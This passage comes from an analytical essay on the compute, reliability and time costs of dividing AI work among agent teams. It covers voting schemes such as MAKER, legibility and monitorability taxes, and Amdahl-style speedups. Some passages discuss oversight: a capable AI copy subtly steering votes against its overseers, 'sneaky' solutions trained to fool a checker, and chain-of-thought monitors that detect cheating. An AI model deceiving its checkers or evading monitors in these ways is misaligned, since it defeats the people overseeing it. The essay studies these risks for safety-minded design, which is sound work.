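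Sajjadi Mohammadabadi looked for the same pattern across nine published studies, with 516 different team set-ups. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten a single answer from a single model. When teams were compared instead with a vote among several independent answers, 53 of those wins disappeared. Against baselines that used voting or had a matched budget, teams were 4.2 percentage points less accurate on average, and were no more accurate in 74% of comparisons. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the average is weak evidence about agent teams in general. The results for one method are more informative. Its developers reported that it beat their own baselines by 8.9 points, but it lost by 2.4 when other researchers tested it.

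Most of these experiments give every agent all the evidence. A project that splits work for safety deliberately gives each agent only part of it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested that case, on a small scale. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had to choose among four candidates. All five received the same four criteria, which favoured the wrong candidate, and each also received two of six further criteria that favoured the right one. They could find the right candidate only by pooling their criteria.

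One model that saw all the evidence chose correctly 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens. The five agents used 23,604 tokens in their debate and were right 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They mentioned all of their private criteria in only 6% of cases, and when four agents agreed on the wrong candidate, the fifth almost never disagreed. The agents did slightly better, at 24.8%, when the debate messages came from unrelated questions. Much stronger models would surely pool their evidence better than this one. But extra compute does not fix the failure in this experiment. The debate used 30 times as many tokens as the single model, and κ still has no finite value.

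### Which tasks gain from a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison so far. The researchers, most of them at Google, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five arrangements on six benchmarks. This made 260 configurations instead of 270 because Anthropic had withdrawn one model before they ran the last two benchmarks. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and limit on total steps.

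One arrangement was a single agent. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and the software simply joined their answers. In a centralised team, an orchestrator handed out the work, checked the results and combined them. In a decentralised team, all the agents discussed the task in rounds until they agreed. A hybrid team had an orchestrator and some direct discussion between workers.

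| Arrangement | Reasoning turns per task | Overhead | Tokens per success, relative to one agent | Tasks solved | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | – | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 1.6 | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 2.8 | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 3.1 | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 5.0 | 45.2% | 5.1 |

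The overhead column matches the increase in turns, not tokens. The hybrid team took 44.3 turns and the single agent took 7.2, which is 6.15 times as many, or 515% more. Kim and colleagues also describe these figures as token budgets of 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's. Yet they report elsewhere that every system used the same number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per attempt. Both descriptions can be true only if the extra tokens were messages and repeated context rather than reasoning. The column for tokens per success is the closest to κ. By that measure, teams needed on average between 1.6 and 5 times as many tokens as the single agent to complete the same number of tasks.

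The averages hide very large differences between tasks.

| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (entry-level analyst work) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts on the web) | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks with 16 tools) | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
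| PlanCraft (planning in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The changes are relative to the single agent, so +80.8% means that the centralised team solved 63.1% of the financial tasks and the single agent solved 34.9%. In those tasks, one worker could read company filings while another read the news and a third looked at operations. The single agent went through the sources one at a time and ran out of steps before it had covered enough of them.

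PlanCraft is the opposite case. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall in three turns. The centralised team gave one agent the recipe, a second the inventory and a third the crafting. The recipe lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had anything useful to do, and the team used up steps it needed on messages.

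Kim and colleagues derived a rule of thumb from these results that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. In their fitted equation, the benefit of more agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236 × P, where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The benefit reaches zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of roughly 45%. When they later added SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the rule matched the results for 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

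The rule is only approximate. The 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and its confidence interval would put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The equation explains only about 37% of the variation across configurations not used to fit it, and the term that produces the threshold loses statistical significance after a correction for having only six benchmarks. The two later benchmarks used just 20 tasks per configuration, so a single score there could easily be 20 points off. Two benchmarks in the table break the rule in opposite directions, since some teams improved on Workbench's 62.9% baseline and an orchestrator scored below Terminal-Bench's 34.4% baseline. Whether the parts of a task depend on each other seems to matter at least as much as how hard the task is.

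Kim and colleagues estimated error amplification from the tokens in the agents' logs, as a measure of how much extra work coordination failures caused. It reached 17.2 when nobody checked the workers' answers and 4.4 when an orchestrator did. But the share of tasks that teams failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3, and error amplification no longer predicted performance after adjusting for the other measures. The lower value with an orchestrator still supports central checking, which cut mistakes caused by leaving out earlier information to about 8% of cases, from 16–25% for single agents.

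Larger teams would use more tokens. The number of turns grew roughly with the 1.7th power of the number of agents, and extending the fitted curve gives 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. The curve is based on too few team sizes and arrangements to predict token use for a team of a thousand. It does agree with the token formula for debates, in which the number of tokens used for messages grows with the square of the team size.

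### Cheap workers under a strong planner

In most of these experiments, all the agents in a team were copies of one model. Anthropic's June 2025 research system already combined models of different sizes, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers. It scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's own research evaluation, according to the passage Willison quotes. Anthropic's teams used about 3.75 times as many tokens as its single agents, so each point took about twice as many tokens, assuming the same ratio held on this evaluation. Another AI model graded the answers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude research agent*.

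By 2026 the price gap between large and small models had become wide enough to change the result. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, while the smaller Sonnet 5 cost $2 and $10. *Coordinator pattern* (Abrams, 2026), a worked example in Anthropic's developer documentation, compared two ways of finding the entrance fees and reservation rules of ten American national parks. In one, Fable 5 planned the search and sent one worker per park, but never opened a web page itself. In the other, Fable 5 worked alone.

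Both read about the same amount, but Sonnet 5 did most of the team's reading. The team cost about 2.5 times less and finished sooner. κ was therefore close to 1 in tokens and about 0.4 in money. The saving came from using the smaller model, which splitting the work made possible.

The size of the saving also depends on the instructions. By default, Fable 5 checked one source per fact and cost less than the team. Abrams therefore told it to confirm every fact with two sources, reasoning that the team already did so, although the workers' instructions didn't require it. Dividing the work into narrower pieces raised the bill because every worker has a fixed start-up cost. Both versions listed the ten largest parks from memory and mistakenly included Kings Canyon instead of Great Smoky Mountains. The workers carefully verified the facts about each park, but nobody checked the list used to assign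 their work.

Anthropic reported a similar saving on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are very hard to find on the web. With Fable 5 planning and Sonnet 5 working, the system reached 96% of Fable 5's score at 46% of the cost, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*. Claude Fast reports that the pair got 86.8% correct at $18.53 per problem, while Fable 5 alone got 90.8% at $40.56, which works out to about $21 against $45 per correct answer. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of hard programming tasks, Anthropic had Sonnet 5 do the work and consult Fable 5 about once per task, which achieved 92% of Fable 5's score at 63% of the cost.

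The advantage vanished on smaller tasks. Claude Fast also reports an experiment by Lance Martin, an Anthropic engineer, on an easier subset of BrowseComp, where each problem takes about 0.37 million tokens of reading, compared with about 31 million in the full set. Combining the two models reportedly cost 60% more than using Fable 5 alone and did no better. This is one engineer's result, reported second-hand, but simple arithmetic explains why it could happen.

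Suppose the planner writes a 2,000-token brief and the worker replies with a 2,000-token report. At the July prices, writing and reading the two messages costs $0.144. Every million tokens the worker reads in the planner's place saves $8, so the handoff breaks even when the worker reads 18,000 tokens. Delegating half a million tokens of reading saves about $4, but delegating the lookup of a single fact on a short page loses money.

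Price changes have since made this arrangement less favorable. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the newer model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Sonnet 5 has cost $3 and $15 since its introductory price ended in August. The same handoff now breaks even at about 26,000 tokens. If the BrowseComp runs used the same number of tokens at the new prices, the team would cost between 46% and 86% as much as Fable working alone, depending on the workers' share of its bill. The real saving may be smaller, because the price of rereading stored text fell even faster, from $1 to $0.20 per million tokens. That drop helps a single agent with a long history most.

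A cheap team also needs capable workers. In 2025, Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models on web browsing and found that a centralised team gained more from strong workers than from a strong orchestrator. Their weak models included GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were much less able than Sonnet 5. It also isn't safe to use the strong model only for planning at the start. In another of Martin's experiments, the options that Fable 5 initially ranked higher tended to work less well. Fable 5 helped by checking in as Sonnet 5 worked, because Sonnet 5 tended to keep making small improvements to an unpromising approach. Together they achieved about 90% of what Fable 5 achieved alone, at about 34% of the token cost.

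### The compute ratio by type of task

The table below gives rough values of κ based on these results. For Kim and colleagues, κ is a team's number of turns divided by its success rate, both relative to the single agent's. On PlanCraft, for example, the independent team took 1.58 times as many turns and solved 30% as many tasks, so κ is about 5. Kim and colleagues applied the same turn counts to every benchmark, so a team's κ differs between benchmarks only because of its success rate. The figures for Tran and Kiela count thinking tokens per correct answer on MuSiQue.

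| Type of task | κ | Measured in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading many sources, with cheap workers under a strong planner | 0.4–0.5 | Dollars, July 2026 | Abrams, Claude Fast |
| The same models with little to read | 1.6 | Dollars, July 2026 | Claude Fast |
| Questions that link several facts and fit in one context | 1.2–2.3 | Thinking tokens | Tran and Kiela |
| Financial analysis with separable parts | 1–3.6 | Turns | Kim and colleagues |
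| Fixing software and office tasks | 1.8–6.3 | Turns | Kim and colleagues |
| Planning in which each step depends on the last | 5–10 | Turns | Kim and colleagues |
| Choices that need evidence split among small models | No finite value | Tokens | Sajjadi Mohammadabadi |

Dividing by the success rate assumes that a project can recognise a failure and that retrying might work. If the team fails at the same tasks every time, repeating them wastes tokens, and the true κ for those tasks is infinite. The table also leaves out most of the checking that a safety-minded project would add to each step.

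A large project will contain several of these types of task, and the ones that split badly will use most of the compute. Suppose that a unified agent would spend 70% of its compute on searching and reading and 30% on closely connected design work, and that κ is 0.5 for the reading and 6 for the design. The decomposed version then uses 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.15 times the compute, and the design work accounts for 84% of it. If one agent did all the design and only the reading went to a team, κ for the whole project would fall to 0.65. That arrangement uses the least compute, but one capable agent would then make all the design decisions in a single long line of reasoning, which splitting the work for safety is meant to prevent.

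## What it costs to make every step reliable

Checking adds to the compute ratios for agent teams, and longer tasks need more checking. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps without a mistake. Over 1,000 steps, the chance falls to about 1 in 23,000. Over a million steps, it is effectively zero, with more than 4,000 zeros after the decimal point. To have a 90% chance of finishing a million steps without a mistake, the agent could average only about one mistake in ten million steps.

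Many projects can tolerate a few mistakes, and a good agent notices some of its own. But one bad step can ruin a database engine that must never lose a confirmed record, so its builders have to catch errors as they happen.

### One worker for each step

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, worked out the cost of making every step reliable in their system, MAKER. MAKER divides a task into the smallest possible steps and gives each one to a fresh worker, which receives only the instructions and the current state of the work. The worker returns an action and the new state, and the software passes that state to the next worker.

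Several workers attempt each step independently, and their answers count as votes. Voting continues until one answer has k more votes than any other. Before counting a vote, the software discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, and asks for another. It discards badly formatted answers, even though it could often repair them, because they tend to come from a worker whose reasoning has gone wrong. In the main experiment, about 0.1% of short answers were wrong, compared with about 10% of answers longer than about 700 tokens.

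### The arithmetic of voting

Let p be the chance that one worker gets a step right, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong workers give the same wrong answer. The chance that the vote picks the right answer is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If k = 3, for example, the right answer might win by 5 votes to 2. Each sequence of votes with that score has probability p⁵(1 − p)². Reversing every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins 5 to 2, with probability p²(1 − p)⁵. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))³ times as likely as the second. This ratio is the same for every sequence won by the right answer and its reverse, because the winner always finishes exactly three votes ahead. The odds in favour of the right answer are therefore (p/(1 − p))^k to 1, or 729 to 1 when p = 0.9 and k = 3.

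Each vote increases the right answer's lead by 2p − 1 on average, so a step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes. The table shows the smallest k that gives at least a 90% chance of completing a million steps without an error.

| Chance that one worker is right (p) | Lead needed (k) | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 40 | 200 |
| 51% | 402 | about 20,000 |

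κ is about 4 for workers who are right 99% of the time and 10 for workers who are right 90% of the time, compared with one unchecked pass through the same steps, which would almost certainly fail. κ rises steeply as p approaches one half. Below one half, the worst-case vote picks the wrong answer more often than the right one, and extra votes make a wrong result more likely.

Making the task longer adds little to the cost of each step. When p = 0.9, each extra vote of lead makes a wrong result about nine times rarer, so a task ten times as long needs a lead only about one vote larger. In general, the required lead, k, grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. Each step takes roughly k votes, so the total cost grows as s ln s. At p = 0.9, a task of a billion steps would need k = 11 and about 14 votes per step, compared with 10 votes per step for a million steps.

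This cheap scaling depends on giving each worker very little to do. If a worker carries out m steps before anyone votes, its whole answer is right only if all m steps are, and two workers who each made a different mistake don't agree on anything. The compute per step, counted in single attempts at that step, is then about k / (p^(m−1) × (2p − 1)). For a million steps at p = 0.99, the results are:

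| Steps per worker (m) | Lead needed (k) | Compute per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 3 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 3 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | about 47,000 |

Meyerson and colleagues recommend one step per worker, but by their own formula, ten steps per worker is slightly cheaper at this error rate. Grouping would save more in practice, because the formula leaves out the fixed cost of giving every worker its instructions. If cost is the only concern, a project should group a few steps together. A project that splits its work to limit what each worker can do might accept the higher cost of single steps.

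### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) describes an Apple study in which single reasoning models failed completely beyond about eight disks, which take 255 moves.

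The researchers first measured several models' error rates on a random sample of moves and used the formulas to project the cost of the full puzzle. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, made the fewest mistakes, and GPT-4.1 nano had the lowest price per token among the proprietary models. But GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, had the best combination of price and accuracy, so its projected cost was thousands of dollars lower than that of the other proprietary models. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have cost even less, but the service that ran it was less reliable.

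For a 95% chance of success with GPT-4.1 mini, an answer needed a lead of three votes at each step. The system solved the puzzle without an error. It needed at least 3.1 million answers, and one of the shortest was 256 tokens long. At OpenAI's list price of $1.60 per million output tokens, 3.1 million answers of that length would cost about $1,300, and the longer answers and the prompts add to that. Few steps needed more than three votes, so the first three votes at each step used almost all the compute.

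This cost depends heavily on what it is compared with. A unified agent that could write code would solve the puzzle with a short program, and κ would be above a million relative to that agent. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this. They chose the puzzle to test whether models can carry out a very long series of instructions, and they gave the workers no tools. The experiment is good evidence that voting can keep a long chain of model calls free of errors, but it doesn't show that voting is an economical way to do work that a program can do.

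### Mistakes that voters share

The formula assumes that workers' mistakes are independent. In two runs over the same 10,000 random moves, GPT-4.1 mini got no move wrong in both runs, which is some evidence for independence. But in the full puzzle, the first two votes at a step were both wrong more often than independence would predict, especially when the software repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them.

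One move took 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and some workers mistook the bottom disk of the third peg for the top one and proposed an illegal move. They disagreed about the position after that move, and since each vote covered both the move and the new position, the wrong votes were split between two answers. If they had agreed on the position, those votes would have gone to a single wrong answer, which would have been harder to outvote.

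A small test cannot rule out such steps. Suppose that on one step in a million, most workers make the same mistake. A sample of 10,000 steps has a 1% chance of including such a step, but a million-step task has a 63% chance of including at least one. On that step, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) calls this kind of agreement "confabulation consensus" and attributes it to shared training data, the wording of prompts and the influence of agents on one another.

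If workers' judgements overlap even modestly, voting can't reduce the error rate below a certain level. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models each agent's judgement as the sum of a part shared by all agents and a private part. Adding agents averages out the private parts but leaves the shared one. If each agent is right 99% of the time and the shared part accounts for a quarter of the variation in their judgements, a majority of infinitely many agents is still wrong about 1.6 times in a million. A million-step task then has about a 19% chance of finishing without an error, however much the project spends on votes.

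Projects can make errors less alike by rewording the prompt for each voter or by using several different models, although a mixed group includes workers that are more expensive or less accurate than the best choice. The way a team passes votes along also affects the result. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) compares a supervisor who receives nine votes directly with three leads who each collect three. If the leads pass on only their group's majority, four wrong votes can beat five right ones by winning two groups 2 to 1. Passing on the vote counts prevents this and requires one extra bit per lead.

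### Steps with no single right answer

MAKER counts votes by looking for identical answers. This works in the Towers of Hanoi, where every position has one correct next move. But three workers asked to choose a storage format for a database engine might return three different, sensible designs, and none would have a majority.

Christiano ran into this difficulty in 2016, when he proposed a similar scheme called reliability amplification. Three copies of an AI discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. They vote on which proposals to approve, and the scheme picks at random from those with the most approvals. If each copy fails 1% of the time, and the two sound copies can always recognise a bad proposal, the group fails only when at least two copies fail, about 0.03% of the time. He needed the lower failure rate because errors multiply at every level of his trees.

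Christiano gave an example in which no such reduction is possible. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random. If the copies can't recognise one another's good answers, they can't tell which answer is bad, and the error rate stays at 1%. Long tasks add another problem, because each copy may have its own plan. If the group takes one copy's first step and that copy later fails, the others can't continue its plan. He concluded that the copies would have to agree on a shared plan as they went. MAKER avoids this problem by giving every worker the same plan and a full description of the current position.

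Christiano also wanted protection against a different kind of failure from a misread peg, the rare case in which a copy acts against the interests of the people it works for. A vote helps if the bad copy is no more capable than the others. A much more capable one could influence which of the other two proposals wins, and could pick one with a flaw too subtle for the others to notice. Small workers with very limited tasks, like MAKER's, are some protection against this. His scheme also assumes that failures are rare on every question. If a question misleads each copy 60% of the time, a majority of three gets it wrong 65% of the time.

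MAKER's other main limitation is that somebody has to know the steps in advance. The prompt gave every worker an exact rule for finding the next move. If the last move was not of the smallest disk, the worker should move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. Cognizant, whose researchers developed MAKER with the University of Texas at Austin, describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan".

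In a small follow-up experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had the workers find the plan as well. Some workers proposed ways to split a multiplication problem into two simpler ones, and others voted on the proposals. More workers then solved the pieces and combined the results, again by voting. With enough votes, the system got every five-digit multiplication right and 95% of the six-digit ones. That is a real improvement on a single call to the model, but one multiplication needs at least 750 calls if every branch splits five times and k is 3. Multiplication also has one right answer and well-known ways to split it, which most design work lacks.

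### When a program can do the checking

Voting is an expensive substitute for a check. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the random redundancy of MAKER's votes from a sound local check, which never passes a wrong answer. With a sound check, a project only has to repeat a step until an answer passes, which takes 1/p attempts on average, where p is the chance that an attempt is right. Workers who are right 90% of the time would need 1.1 attempts per step instead of 10 votes. Workers who are right only 10% of the time would need 10 attempts, but voting among them could fail completely.

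The check then rejects mistakes that the workers share, though each rejection means another attempt. The method still fails if the workers never find a right answer, and the project has to pay for writing and running the check. In the database example, a program can cut the power at a random moment and compare the records before and after. Mathematical proofs that a computer can verify are the cleanest case, because the check covers the whole argument. For steps like these, κ could be close to 1 if the check is cheap.

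### The price of readable work

Much work has no such program, so a person or a weaker AI has to read it, and AI models don't automatically produce work that others can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues studied this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using models from the GPT-4 family and school maths problems. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

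The researchers then trained the model against a much smaller checker. In each round, the checker learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The large model then earned rewards for convincing the checker, with correct solutions in a "helpful" role and incorrect ones in a "sneaky" role. The next round's checker also trained on these solutions, so it became harder to fool.

By the end, contractors could judge the helpful solutions as well as they could judge the original model's, and the model was much more accurate than at the start. But it was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference a legibility tax.

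A project that can recognise failures and try again can make up for lower accuracy with more compute. Suppose the hard-to-read model solves 90% of problems and the readable one 80%. With retries, they need an average of 1.11 and 1.25 attempts per solved problem, so κ is about 1.13. That would be a small increase in compute in return for a checker that people can trust. Kirchner and colleagues also suggest that a model could reason in any form and then write a separate proof for the reader, which would avoid the loss of accuracy but use some extra tokens.

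The method worked well when the checker had used between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the large model's training compute. A checker at one ten-thousandth was too weak. With a checker as large as the model itself, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The method also needs problems with known answers, at least in the form tested. The results cover only simple maths, and the tax could be quite different for designing a database.

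A related cost arises when people monitor a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested how well a second model could read the first model's chain of thought, the text it writes before it answers, and predict things such as whether it had cheated. Monitors did much better with the chain of thought than with only the actions and final answers.

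OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model that reasons for longer can match a large model that reasons briefly, and its reasoning is easier to monitor because more of it appears as text, but it uses more compute when it runs. OpenAI calls this extra compute the monitorability tax, and uses the same name for the slight loss of ability when a developer puts a fixed amount of compute into a small model instead of a large one. The alignment tax can likewise take the form of extra compute or lower performance.

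OpenAI did not give a single figure for the extra compute. Its comparison also leaves out how long each answer takes, which matters in a race because a long chain of thought might delay every step on the critical path. OpenAI trained each model only once, so some differences between them could be chance. The models were similar enough in maths, science and coding for the comparison to be useful, but the extra compute might help less on unfamiliar tasks.

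For some work, the monitor can instead ask the model a follow-up question after it has answered, such as whether it used a hint, and read the reasoning behind the reply. OpenAI found that this made models easier to monitor, especially when they had originally reasoned only briefly. A project could ask such questions only about suspicious steps, which would take less compute than having the model reason longer on every step.

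In 2026 OpenAI released many of the tests and added results to its published reports on o3, GPT-5 and two later models, so readers can compare monitorability across these models. The scores should be read with some care, because one test assumes that a model has cheated if it passes a coding task with a supposedly impossible length limit, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid 93-character program for a task with a limit of 96.

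Other research also suggests that the tax depends on the model. *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, a 2026 paper, found only a weak and inconsistent link between a model's capability and how easy it is to monitor. In one small model, training that made the reasoning much easier to monitor also substantially reduced performance. A project therefore has to measure the tax on the model it plans to use and the work it plans to do.

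### Checking each step or starting again

The alternative to checking every step is to run the whole task, test the result, and start again if it is wrong. Its cost grows exponentially with the length of the task. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, a perfect run of 50 steps takes 1.7 attempts on average, which is cheaper than voting at about 2 votes per step. The two methods cost the same at about 70 steps. At 500 steps, starting again takes 152 attempts on average, while voting still takes about 2 votes per step for a 95% chance of a perfect result.

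A unified agent that finds and fixes nine out of ten of its own mistakes would do better, moving the break-even point to about 700 steps. But that agent would also have to recognise a failed run at the end, which may be harder than checking one step. Even if making each step readable added 50% to the compute used for voting, the break-even points would rise only to about 110 and 1,100 steps. For a long task with clear steps, checking each step along the way can take far less compute than repeatedly attempting the whole task.

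## How much calendar time parallel work saves

Checking can multiply a project's compute without adding much calendar time. If a step needs three votes, as in MAKER, three workers can vote at once, and the step takes only as long as the slowest vote. But small waits add up when steps must happen in order. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) found that with fixed assignments, the slowest agent in a team took a median of 2.64 seconds longer than the average one. The same wait at each of a million consecutive steps would add a month.

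### Work and the critical path

Two numbers describe how fast a parallel job can go. The total work, W, is the time one worker would need to do every step, and C is the length of the critical path. N workers can't finish sooner than W/N, even if they divide the work perfectly, and they can't finish sooner than C. If no worker sits idle while a step is ready to start, they need at most

W/N + C

This follows from splitting the hours into those when all N workers are busy and those when at least one is free. The busy hours total at most W/N, because by then the workers would have finished all the work. In the other hours, a free worker has nothing ready to start, so every step that can run is already running, including the next step of the longest remaining chain. That chain therefore gets shorter throughout these hours, so they total at most C.

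In the invented database project, a unified agent needs 1,000 hours and κ is 4. If all workers use compute at the same rate as that agent, the decomposed version contains 4,000 hours of work. Its critical path is 400 hours, so ten workers need at most 800 hours and 100 workers need at most 440. Dividing by the unified agent's time gives a bound on the slowdown,

σ ≤ κ/N + c

where c is the critical path as a share of the unified agent's time, here 0.4. Seven workers are enough to guarantee a σ below 1, leaving aside the time people spend on review. Anthropic puts the usual token use of agent teams at 3 to 10 times that of a single agent. At κ = 10, the same guarantee would take 17 workers.

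A large κ therefore doesn't slow a project that can run enough workers at once, but a long critical path does. If handoffs and checks make that path longer than the unified agent's whole job, c is above 1 and no number of workers can bring σ below 1.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, from 1967, covers the simplest case, in which a share s of a job has to happen in order and the rest divides perfectly among N workers:

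speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If a job takes one worker 100 hours and 10% of it is strictly sequential, ten workers can finish the other 90 hours of work in 9 hours. The whole job then takes 19 hours, which is 5.3 times faster. With 100 workers it takes 10.9 hours, which is 9.2 times faster. The speedup can never exceed 10, because even a million workers would still need the ten sequential hours.

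The law assumes coordination takes no time. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adds a coordination efficiency, E, and replaces N with N × E. At E = 0.5, five workers speed up the same job 2.2 times instead of 3.6, and 100 workers still speed it up 8.5 times. If E stayed constant, a project could make up for poor coordination by adding workers. But agents that all talk to one another exchange more messages as the team grows, so E probably falls. Past some size, adding another worker could slow the team down.

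Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed amount of work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) points out that even when agents can't finish one problem sooner, they can still get through a larger number of routine problems in the same time. That helps a company with a backlog much more than a project racing to finish one thing.

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents. Each job had 20 programming subtasks, and they varied how many depended on earlier ones, so that about 90%, 50% or 20% of the job could run in parallel. For five agents, the maximum speedups under the law are 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times, respectively. Jobs with more parallel work sped up more, but two of the three models fell clearly short of the limit on the most parallel jobs.

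The speedup also depended on who divided the work. When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, the median speedup across all runs was 1.36. When the agents chose their own, it was 0.88, so the typical team was slower than one agent. These agents overwrote each other's files, started subtasks before the ones they depended on were ready, and spent rounds exchanging messages without finishing anything. The median team that chose its own work failed 19 tests along the way, compared with 4 for teams with assigned work. Teams that chose their own work did lose less time to slow members, because a fast agent could pick up whatever remained.

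### When a team is faster than one agent

Lower σ comes from doing steps at the same time, and higher σ from everything workers do only because they are separate. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, turned this into a rule for any group of subtasks that could run at once. Splitting the group saves time only if

sum of the subtask times > slowest subtask + re-exploration + alignment

Re-exploration is the time workers spend rediscovering what the planner already knew. Alignment is the time spent making their separate results fit together.

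One of Lin and colleagues' test jobs was a mathematics textbook with six chapters and four appendices. The planner estimated each part's length in output tokens, as a stand-in for time. If the chapters are equally long, its estimates imply about 14,000 tokens each. One agent would write all 84,000, while a team would wait for only one chapter plus 2,500 tokens of agreed notation, about a fifth as long. The appendices were about 3,400 tokens each on the same assumption, but they had to cite exact theorem numbers from every chapter, so the planner estimated 6,000 tokens for alignment. Its estimates still favored a team, at 9,400 tokens against 13,600 for one agent. But the whole book came out faster when one agent wrote the appendices in order, at 45–51 words per second against 34–41. Lin and colleagues therefore split a group only when the predicted speedup is above 1.9.

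The researchers counted tokens because models are bad at predicting how long their own work will take. Over 59 subtasks, the correlation between predicted and actual time was 0.16, compared with 0.77 for tokens. A project in a race therefore shouldn't base its schedule on its agents' time estimates.

Across nine writing and coding jobs, their system took an average of 483 seconds and a single agent took 1,232, which gives a σ of about 0.4. Their system also scored slightly higher on quality. A competing multi-agent system took only 229 seconds, but it wrote a quarter as many words as the single agent and scored much lower, so its time can't be used to estimate σ.

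Much of the advantage came from giving every worker a copy of the planner's whole conversation. When Lin and colleagues removed this feature on four of the jobs, output fell from 43 words per second to 31, which was still faster than the single agent's 22. A project that splits its work to limit what each worker knows couldn't share the whole conversation, so it should expect a σ closer to the result without sharing.

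### What the measurements add up to

Anthropic cut research time by up to 90% by running steps in parallel. A 90% cut is a tenfold speedup, so by Amdahl's law less than a tenth of the work can have been sequential. This is plausible for web research, where agents spend much of their time waiting for pages. But Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) attributes the saving to parallel tool calls, and one agent can also request several pages at once. A rival's unified agent could therefore get some of the same saving.

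*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also reports widely different times. A team built from a small model, Qwen3-8B, answered in 7.9 seconds on average. The same model working alone with the same kinds of tools took 21.8 seconds, and a model four times larger took 32.9. These versions didn't reason before acting, and on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, the team got 12.7% right and the large model 20.6%. When the team's orchestrator and the large model both reasoned first, the team and the large model tied on GAIA, and each did better on some of the other four benchmarks. The team then took 8.5 seconds and the large model 34.3, a σ of about 0.25.

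None of that saving came from parallel work, because the team's workers ran one after another. The small model alone, with reasoning, took 24.8 seconds, so part of the saving came from using a smaller model. Most of the rest came from shorter prompts, because the orchestrator received a compact summary at each step instead of the full history.

The results are less favourable for building whole programs. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) let OpenAI's models either work alone or delegate to subagents on 30 randomly chosen tasks from each of two benchmarks.

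| Benchmark and model | One agent (minutes) | With subagents (minutes) | σ | Cost multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.6 | 19.3 | 0.73 | 3.8 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 39.3 | 40.2 | 1.02 | 3.2 |
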